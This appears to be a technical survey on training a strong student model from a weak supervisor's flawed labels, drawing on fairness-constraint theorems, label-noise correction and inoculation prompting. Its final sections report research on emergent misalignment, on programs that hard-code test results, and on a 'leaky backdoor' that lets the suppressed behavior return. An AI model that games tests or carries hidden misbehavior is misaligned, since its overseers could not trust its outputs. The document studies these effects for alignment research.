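No published experiment appears to have trained a weak-to-strong student against an adversary that tries to predict errors in the weak labels. The research group EleutherAI tested several other changes to the training, using a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement, but most of the changes didn't help.

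In one test, EleutherAI trained a simple classifier on the student's activations to predict the weak labels, dropped the 10% of examples where the classifier's predictions differed most from those labels, and trained the student on the rest. This did worse than plain training, as did replacing the labels with the classifier's predictions. Training a new copy of the student on the first student's answers did not consistently help. The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. If so, a penalty could recover little more from models of this size, though the group warns that its negative results may not hold for larger ones.

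## When a constraint that costs fit to biased labels recovers the truth

The accuracy limits for invariant representations count every disagreement with the training labels as an error. When some of those labels are wrong, disagreeing with them can make a model more accurate, as it does for the truthful student in Case A. The limits still apply to agreement with the labels, but not to accuracy.

### Accuracy on biased labels and on true labels

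Fairness researchers usually assume that a constraint lowers accuracy, because the best classifier in a restricted set can't be more accurate than the best one in the full set. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) still describes this as the general case. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, point out that this argument holds only for the labels used to measure accuracy. Researchers often blame biased labels for unfair classifiers, then test their improved classifiers on labels with the same bias.

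Wick and colleagues measured accuracy on both biased and unbiased labels, using simulated data and COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants. For COMPAS, they treated the recorded outcomes as the truth and added bias to the labels. They trained classifiers on the biased labels and enforced demographic parity to different degrees. The fairer classifiers were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones.

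These results assumed that the true labels were unrelated to the protected attribute. On a version of COMPAS where they were related, enforcing parity lowered accuracy on the true labels when label bias was small, and helped only when the bias was large. At that point, assuming parity was still wrong but did less harm than trusting the labels.

In a medical imaging example from *False Confidence* (2026), a model that outlines vertebrae in scans scored 0.897 against experts' labels, where 1 is a perfect overlap. The same outlines scored 0.973 against labels from a second model trained partly on the same data, because the two models shared errors. A student tested on its own supervisor's labels would look too accurate for a similar reason.

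### Blum and Stangl's recovery theorem

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness constraint can lead a learner trained on biased labels to the classifier that is best on the true labels. They consider decisions such as hiring, with an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B, which makes up a share r of the population. The best classifier that the available information allows, h*, accepts the same share p of each group. It is wrong at random with probability η in both groups, because the information isn't enough to decide every case correctly.

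The labels for group A are correct, but the data on group B can be biased in two ways. First, some people may be missing. Each truly qualified person stays in the data with probability β₊ and each unqualified person with probability β₋. Second, the labeler marks each remaining qualified person as unqualified with probability ν.

The constraint is equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to accept the same share of qualified people in both groups. The learner has only the biased labels, so it must check the constraint against them.

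Suppose there are 4,000 applicants, 3,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. Half of each group looks promising. 90% of the promising applicants and 10% of the others are qualified, so η is 0.1. The data include every applicant, but the labeler rejects 60% of the qualified applicants in group B.

| | Labeled qualified | Labeled unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, promising | 1,350 | 150 |
| Group A, not promising | 150 | 1,350 |
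| Group B, promising | 180 | 320 |
| Group B, not promising | 20 | 480 |

Only 36% of the promising applicants in group B have a positive label, so the classifier that fits the labels best rejects the whole group. This classifier disagrees with 500 labels (12.5%) but is wrong about 800 applicants (20%): 300 in group A and all 500 qualified applicants in group B.

Under equal opportunity, a classifier that accepts nobody in group B must also reject everyone labeled qualified in group A. Rejecting all applicants would mean disagreeing with 1,700 labels. The classifier h* satisfies the constraint by accepting 90% of those labeled qualified in each group (1,350 of 1,500 and 180 of 200). It disagrees with 640 labels (16%) and is wrong about 400 applicants (10%), the lowest true error possible. The constraint raises the error on the biased labels by 3.5 points and halves the true error.

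In general, h* has the lowest biased error of all classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r × [(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

In the example the two expressions are 0.53 and 0.83. The proof has four steps.

1. The bias affects qualified people in group B equally often whether or not they look promising. The share of labeled-qualified people whom h* accepts therefore stays the same, so h* satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data.
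2. Any other classifier departs from h* by rejecting some promising people, accepting some unpromising ones, or both. If it does both within a group, one can undo the two departures together, in a ratio that keeps the acceptance rate of the labeled-qualified fixed. This lowers the biased error, so only classifiers with one kind of departure per group remain.
3. Equal opportunity then forces the same departure, of the same size, in both groups. The biased error changes linearly with that size, so the lowest error is at one end of the range: h*, rejecting everyone or accepting everyone.
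4. The first condition means that h* beats rejecting everyone, and the second that it beats accepting everyone.

When nobody is missing, the second condition always holds and the first simplifies to 2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η. With the numbers above, recovery works until group B exceeds about 74% of the applicants. Group A has to be large enough that contradicting its correct labels would worsen the fit more than contradicting the wrong labels in group B.

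The constraint is also unnecessary when the bias is mild. If the labeler turns down fewer than 44% of the qualified applicants in group B, most of the promising ones keep a positive label, and plain training finds h*. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports a similar pattern on COMPAS for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives, was 0.67 with no flipped labels, 0.68 when 20% of the disadvantaged group's positives were flipped, 0.58 at 80%, and 0.55 at 100%.

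### Why other constraints recover less

Equalized odds also requires equal acceptance rates among people labeled unqualified. In the example, h* accepts 10% of these people in group A but 40% in group B (320 of 800), because many of those in group B are actually qualified. Equalized odds therefore excludes h*. The best classifier it allows treats group B as h* does, but raises group A's rate to 40% by making worse decisions for that group. It rejects 3.75% of group A's promising applicants and accepts 33.75% of the others.

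| Constraint in the hiring example | Error on biased labels | True error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 20% |
| Equal opportunity | 16% | 10% |
| Demographic parity | 16% | 10% |
| Equalized odds | 27.25% | 21.25% |

Equalized odds gives a higher true error here than no constraint. It can recover h* when the only problem is that qualified people in group B are missing at random, because their absence changes how many people have each label but not the share of people with each label that h* accepts.

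Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. It compares acceptance rates without using labels, so it is vulnerable to missing people rather than wrong labels. In Blum and Stangl's counterexample, h* is perfect, half of each group is qualified, and half of the qualified people in group B are missing from the data. h* then accepts half of group A but only a third of the remaining group B, which violates parity.

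Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive exact conditions under which parity recovers the truth. When nobody is missing from the data, these conditions are the same as those for equal opportunity, so the two rows in the table agree. Blum and Stangl also call parity inadequate for wrong labels, which seems too pessimistic given this result.

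Instead of imposing a constraint, one could give group B's positive labels more weight until their weighted share matches group A's. Blum and Stangl prove that this works for missing positives alone and for wrong labels alone, but not always for a mixture. Suppose group B has 120 people, of whom 30 are qualified. If 60 of the unqualified people are missing from the data and the labeler wrongly gives 15 of the qualified people negative labels, then 15 of the remaining 60 people have positive labels. The share is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing, although half of the qualified people have the wrong label.

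The choice of data to constrain also matters. When Wick and colleagues removed positive examples of the protected group from the training data, classifiers that enforced parity on those data overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. A classifier that enforced parity on unlabeled examples from the full population stayed fair and was more accurate. An error-predicting penalty can't be measured on unlabeled examples because it requires true answers.

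### Other distributions and other classifiers

Sharma and Deshpande's proof starts from the probability that a person has a positive label. In group B, the bias lowers this probability from 90% to 36% for promising applicants and from 10% to 4% for the rest. Promising applicants still have the higher probability, so the labels still show who is more likely to be qualified, and only the 50% cutoff is wrong. Equal opportunity leads to a different cutoff for each group, and any cutoff between 4% and 36% gives the right decisions for group B.

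This argument shows that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. It also extends the result to cases where η varies from person to person but stays below some limit under one half. The new cutoff then still falls in the gap between likely and unlikely candidates.

Most real data have no such gap. Sharma and Deshpande create one by comparing the constrained learner with a classifier that may abstain on uncertain cases but is penalized for abstaining. If that classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, the constrained learner makes the same decisions on those cases under the original conditions.

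A more general theorem also covers learners that can choose only from a limited set of classifiers. It requires that the best classifier in the set be fair and remain the best under any distortion of the label probabilities up to a size ε. When nobody is missing, its conditions reduce to rν ≤ ε. With a quarter of the population in group B and ε = 0.05, recovery is guaranteed only if the labeler turns down at most 20% of the qualified, whereas the original theorem, with η = 0.1, allows any rate below 100%.

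### Which labels count as true

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, consider two groups, where the data separate positives from negatives less well in one group than in the other. Requiring equal opportunity then lowers accuracy on the given data, but they prove that there is always some ideal distribution on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate.

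In their example, test scores in the advantaged group average 4 for qualified applicants and 0 for unqualified ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The best cutoff is 2, which misses 2.3% of the qualified. In the other group the averages are 4 and 1, so the best cutoff is 2.5, with an error rate of 6.7%. A cutoff of 2 for both groups satisfies equal opportunity but raises the second group's error rate to 9.1%. But if the second group's unqualified applicants averaged 0 in an unbiased world, 2 would be the best cutoff for that group too.

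The existence of such a world is weak evidence that it is the real one. Dutta and colleagues note that the ideal distributions aren't unique without further assumptions. One could defend imitating the supervisor in the same way, since one can always imagine a world in which the supervisor's labels are correct. Choosing between such worlds requires outside evidence about the truth.

Some recent studies stipulate the missing assumption. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) defines a fair world as one in which protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome. The study used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 67.9% of White applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. Enforcing parity slightly reduced performance on the original test data but slightly improved it on test data adjusted to approximate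 the fair world. That improvement is almost automatic, because the adjustment nearly equalizes the groups' approval rates.

Leininger and colleagues write that equal rates are justified if one presumes that the real differences come entirely from discrimination and biased data collection. A society can choose to treat people on that basis. But whether a piece of code contains a bug is a fact, and a developer's decision that the weak labels ought to be wrong doesn't make them wrong.

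Evidence also suggests that constraints on biased labels don't always help. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes tests in which researchers deliberately corrupted one group's labels. When they raised the corruption from 50% to 75% on a dataset of celebrity photos, the accuracy gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured on the corrupted labels, but the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. A constraint that closed the measured gap could have made the true one larger. However, *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites work that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data.

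### From groups of people to a supervisor's errors

Blum and Stangl's theorem applies directly to some weak supervisors. Suppose a supervisor checks 3,000 pieces of code in Python and 1,000 in C, and half of each contain bugs. The supervisor makes no mistakes on Python or on clean C code, but misses 300 of the 500 C bugs at random. The student can recognize every bug but can't tell which ones the supervisor missed. Plain training teaches it that buggy C code has a 40% probability of being labeled buggy, so it classifies all 500 buggy C pieces as bug-free and is less accurate than its supervisor.

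Requiring equal opportunity between the two languages corrects this. A student that flags every labeled bug in Python must do the same in C. Since it can't distinguish the labeled C bugs from the missed ones, it flags the missed ones too.

Penalizing the student for predicting the supervisor's errors given the true label, with λ above 1, leads to the same answers. Among buggy pieces, the language helps predict those errors, so the penalty stops the student's confidence from depending on it. The supervisor caught 1,700 of the 2,000 bugs, so the student gives every bug an 85% probability of "yes". Both methods need the supervisor to catch more than half of all bugs. In this example, Blum and Stangl's condition is rν < ½, where rν is the share of bugs that the supervisor misses.

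Now suppose that the 300 missed bugs are exactly those in multithreaded C code. A student can learn this pattern and imitate the supervisor perfectly. It then flags 100% of the labeled bugs in both languages, so it satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds without fitting the labels any less well. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that errors within group B are random. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, students repeated supervisor errors on new questions, so real supervisors' errors are at least partly predictable.

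Demographic parity would exclude this imitator, which flags 50% of the Python code and only 20% of the C code. But the student could restore parity by flagging any 300 of the 800 C pieces labeled clean. Each added flag creates one disagreement with the labels, whether or not the piece contains a bug, so the objective doesn't favor flagging the missed bugs. The penalty that uses the true label does favor flagging them, because any output that treats multithreaded bugs differently from other bugs reveals where the supervisor erred.

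Group constraints have the advantage of needing no true labels. The developer only has to know which language each piece is in, and group membership is similarly visible in the fairness results. A supervisor's errors aren't visible without checking. If equal opportunity used those errors in place of groups, it would rule out the truthful student and allow the imitator, as equalized odds on the weak labels does. To favor truth, the constraint has to compare questions with the same true answer.

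Even that comparison can do harm if the student is fallible. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) analyzes a decision-maker that receives one piece of yes/no evidence about each case and doesn't know which of two groups the case belongs to. If the evidence is 90% reliable for both groups, requiring equalized odds on the true labels doesn't reduce accuracy. If it is 100% reliable for one group and 80% for the other, the average is the same, but the only rules that satisfy the constraint ignore the evidence, because any rule that used it would make more mistakes in the second group than in the first.

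The same can happen when the groups are the supervisor's correct and incorrect labels. Suppose that in Case A, the student's evidence is always right where the supervisor is right and 80% reliable where the supervisor errs, and that the student can't tell which questions the supervisor got wrong. Following the evidence makes the student 96% accurate and gives a combined objective of 0.634 + 0.098λ bits. Answering 50% to every question gives 1 bit, because it reveals nothing about the supervisor's errors and so adds no penalty. When λ exceeds about 3.7, a student that ignores the questions therefore scores better on the objective than one that is right 96% of the time.

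## Modelling the errors separately from the answers

The student described so far has a single output, which must predict the weak label without revealing where that label is wrong. A developer could divide this work between an answer component, which produces the student's answer, s, and an error component, which predicts how the supervisor's label will differ from s. Training compares only their combined prediction with the weak labels, and the developer discards the error component afterward.

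The bound on revealed errors then applies to both components together. If c is the error component's output, the same steps as before give

I(s,c;e|y) ≥ H(w|y) − L

If the answer s and the error model c together fit the weak labels closely, the pair must reveal the errors, but s alone doesn't have to. If s always gives the true answer and c identifies every mislabeled question, the loss is zero, and an adversary that already has the true answer learns nothing more about the errors from s. Fitting the weak labels then need not conflict with the penalty, provided that training leads s to give the true answers and c to model the errors.

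### A fixed table of error rates

The simplest error component is a noise transition matrix, a table of how often each true answer receives each label. For Case B it is:

| | Label "yes" | Label "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| No bug | 0.1 | 0.9 |

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to use such a matrix. One, forward correction, passes the answer through the matrix before comparing the result with the weak label. If the answer component gives a probability q that the code has a bug, the forecast probability of a "yes" label is 0.7q + 0.1(1 − q). An answer component that assigns probability 1 to every true answer therefore forecasts "yes" with 70% probability for buggy code and 10% for clean code, and its loss equals the noise floor of 0.675 bits.

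The matrix also helps with the supervisor that misses 60% of bugs, where a truthful student's answers all rounded to "no". If the matrix's top row is 0.4 and 0.6, the answer component can output 100% for buggy code and 0% for clean code.

Backward correction changes the loss instead, using the inverse of the matrix. In Case B, a "yes" label counts as 1.5 times the usual loss for "yes" minus 0.5 times the usual loss for "no". A "no" label counts as 7/6 of the loss for "no" minus 1/6 of the loss for "yes". Buggy code gets a "yes" label 70% of the time, so its average corrected loss is exactly the usual loss for "yes", as if every label were right.

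Patrini and colleagues prove that with either correction, the best model for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. For the proofs, they assume that the supervisor's errors depend only on the true answer and are otherwise random. In their experiments, forward correction did better than backward correction, and errors in estimating the matrix were the main obstacle.

If the student can predict individual errors, even a perfectly accurate matrix doesn't prevent imitation. Suppose the answer component in Case B copies every weak label. The forecast then gives 70% to each of the 400 "yes" labels and 90% to each of the 600 "no" labels, for a loss of

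0.4 × 0.515 + 0.6 × 0.152 ≈ 0.297 bits

The truthful answer component has a loss of 0.675, so training still favors the imitator. A fixed matrix gives no information about particular questions, so any reduction in loss below the floor has to come from the answers.

*Label Noise* (2023) reports that forward-corrected models still overfit, and proposes a lower limit on the training loss, based on the minimum that the noise implies. In Case B that limit would be 0.675 bits. It would remove the reward for pushing the loss any lower, but a student can reach the limit without being truthful, for example by copying every label with low confidence.

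### Learning the error rates from the weak labels

Developers rarely know the matrix in advance. Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues (2014), in *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels*, put it on top of an image classifier as an extra layer and trained both together. They point out that infinitely many pairs of classifier and matrix fit equally well. In Case B, these three pairs all forecast "yes" at 70% for buggy code and 10% for clean code:

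| Probability of a bug: buggy code, clean code | Matrix: bug labeled "yes", clean code labeled "no" | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 0.7, 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 75%, 0% | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 70%, 10% | 1, 1 | 2.0 |

In the bottom row, the answer component has fit all the noise and the matrix does nothing. To prevent this, Sukhbaatar and colleagues propose penalizing the matrix's trace (the sum in the last column), which makes the error component account for as many errors as the fit allows. They prove that the true matrix has the smallest trace if each label is more common when it is the true answer than when any other answer is true. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi et al., 2019) proves that this solution is unique and extends the result to several labelers. On yes/no questions, the condition only requires "yes" labels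 to be more common on buggy code than on clean code, which is true even of the supervisor that misses 60% of bugs.

On photographs of house numbers, Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that an ordinary network tolerated up to 30% of labels being randomly flipped, and a network with the noise layer up to 70%. They applied weight decay to the matrix, which has a similar effect to the trace penalty.

These proofs also assume that the errors don't depend on the question. When the errors do depend on it, no weight on the trace makes the truthful pair the best choice, because combining the true matrix with an imitator gives the same trace as combining it with a truthful answer component, but a loss of 0.297 bits instead of 0.675.

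### Error rates that vary with the question

An error component that reads the question can account for errors that a fixed matrix can't. But Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, note that such a matrix is unidentifiable, meaning that different versions of it fit the same data equally well. In Case B, if both components can learn any rule, all of the following pairs fit the weak labels perfectly:

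| Answer component | Labels treated as errors, out of 1,000 | Weak-label loss | Bits the answer reveals, given the truth | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the weak label | 0 | 0 | 0.675 | 80% |
| Gives the true answer | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Always answers "no bug" | 400 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Gives the opposite of the true answer | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the first row the answer component is the imitator, and in the third the error component accounts for everything. Preferring fewer errors selects the imitator, while preferring more moves the answers away from the weak labels, including the correct ones. Even if the developer knows that exactly 200 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, the errors could be any 200.

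Researchers therefore add assumptions. Cheng and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar error rates. That may help when errors are partly random, but it doesn't rule out the imitator, whose error component gives every input the same error rate of zero. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) assumes that each input has one part that determines the true answer and another that contributes to the noise. For code, the number of threads could belong to both parts, since it affects both whether there is a bug and whether the supervisor notices it. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still assumes that error rates depend only on the true answer.

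Collecting more labels per question is another option. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, model the labels for a question as repeated random draws. They show that with C possible answers, their model needs at least 2C − 1 labels per question, or three for yes/no questions. But a small model that always gives the same label to the same question would only repeat its mistake three times. Nguyen and colleagues generate the additional labels from similar examples, which can correct an isolated error but not one that the small model also makes on all the similar examples.

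The error-predicting penalty can supply part of the missing information. Suppose an adversary with the true label sees only the answer component. The imitator's combined objective is then 0.675λ, while the truthful pair's is zero. Any positive λ rules out imitation, so the threshold at λ = 1 disappears. However, the pairs in the bottom two rows also have an objective of zero, because a constant answer and a consistently false one reveal nothing to this adversary.

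Adding a small term to the loss, k bits for each label that the error component treats as wrong, would put truth ahead of those two pairs. The term averages 0.2k bits per label for truth, 0.4k for a constant answer and 0.8k for the opposite of the truth. It is zero for imitation, so truth beats imitation only if λ is above about 0.3k. The penalty still requires checked questions.

Separation therefore removes the conflict over fit, but the weak labels don't determine which component should learn the errors.

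### Predicting the training signal without the label

Harutyunyan and colleagues separate the noise without a matrix of error rates. In ordinary training, each example changes the classifier's scores in proportion to the gradient, which is the classifier's predicted probabilities minus the given label. In their method, a second network predicts this gradient from the input alone, and the classifier trains on the predicted gradient.

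For example, suppose the classifier gives "yes" a probability of 60%, but the weak label is "no". The actual gradient for "yes" is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, which pushes the probability down. If the second network gives a "yes" label a probability of 70%, the predicted gradient is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, which pushes the probability up slightly. The individual label affects the classifier only through what the second network has learned from it. The second network can also memorize labels, so the researchers penalize large predicted gradients.

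They tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a million clothing images with real labeling errors (Clothing1M). The table gives accuracy on true labels, and each row shows the best variant of the new method.

| Dataset and label errors | Ordinary training | Forward correction, estimated matrix | Predicted gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 80% randomly wrong | 87.2% | 89.1% | 97.7% |
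| CIFAR-10, 60% randomly wrong | 69.0% | 69.7% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, similar classes confused at a rate of 40% | 81.8% | 84.6% | 90.0% |
| Clothing1M, about 40% wrong | 68.9% | 68.7% | 71.4% |

Another variant kept the actual gradients and penalized the classifier when the second network couldn't predict them. It reached only 89.3% on the MNIST task because the penalty had too little influence on the classifier.

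The smallest gain was on Clothing1M, where the errors depend on the image, and a competing method did about as well, at 71.2%. This fits the method's design, because the second network receives the input and can learn any error that the input predicts, then pass it on to the classifier. The method separates what is predictable from what is random, so a weak supervisor's systematic errors, which are predictable, can reach the classifier.

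The same limit applies to finding wrong labels. On the corrupted digits, the distance between predicted and actual gradients was larger for a wrong label than for a correct one 99.87% of the time. If the second network had learned a supervisor's blind spot, its predictions would match the wrong labels and the distance would be small.

### An instruction that accounts for the errors

With language models, an instruction can serve as the error component. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

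They also trained models on narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code. This can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. The effect almost disappeared in testing when the models were trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They think the instruction makes the unwanted behavior less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

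Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea in four settings. In one, every training example was a program that passed the visible test by hard-coding the result. They tried four instructions that asked for such programs, and with two of them the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training.

Another setting is closer to weak labels with patterned errors. In the training data, all restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance had high ratings, and the test data reversed this pattern. An instruction describing the pattern recovered most of the accuracy lost because of it. Instructions that named a different concept, such as food, did much worse.

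Instructions that drew more of the unwanted behavior from the model before training generally worked better. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases, and in the fifth, no instruction drew out any of the behavior. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that instructions often failed to elicit the traits they were meant to account for, and proposed using adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, instead.

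### Later tests of inoculation

Some of the effect may come from the change of prompt between training and testing. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) retested the method in seven setups. In most of them, irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus, also suppressed some of the trained traits. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Using thousands of rephrasings usually restored the wanted trait, but often restored the unwanted one too. Each result came from a single training run. Riché and Warncke still think genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method works well.

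*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a more favorable result. A strong inoculation prompt lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, and trait-eliciting prompts did better than the placebo prompts used as a control.

The unwanted behavior also remains in the model, and Tan and colleagues could bring it back fairly easily with other prompts. Gautam and Shah (2026), in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting*, call the result a "leaky backdoor" and reduce the leak by further training the model to behave consistently across prompts.

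Applying inoculation to weak labels assumes that the developer can describe the supervisor's errors and that the student can already reproduce them from the description. A developer can write "Label this as a reviewer who overlooks multithreading bugs would" only if someone has noticed that the reviewer overlooks them. A student that predicts people well may be able to reproduce the errors from that instruction.

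A general instruction, such as "give the label this supervisor would give", can be written without knowing the errors, but it accounts for the correct labels as well as the wrong ones. Riché and Warncke warn that when an instruction already makes the model produce everything in the training data, the model has little left to learn. The student would then answer new questions much as it did before training. That would be enough if pretraining had already taught it to give true answers, but it would not learn the task from the labels.

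In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add examples that show the model what to keep. In six setups, 5% of the training examples showed the wanted behavior without the unwanted one. The researchers paired these clean examples with varied ordinary prompts, repeated them until they made up 25% of training, and used the inoculation prompt only on the other examples. On average, the models kept more of the wanted behavior and showed less of the unwanted behavior than with standard inoculation. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the improvement didn't come from repetition alone.

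For weak labels, the clean examples would be questions with checked answers. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that treating a bad example as clean substantially increased the unwanted behavior, while giving the inoculation prompt to a clean example made little difference. A developer using this method should therefore leave any label that seems doubtful out of the checked set, even if that makes the set much smaller.
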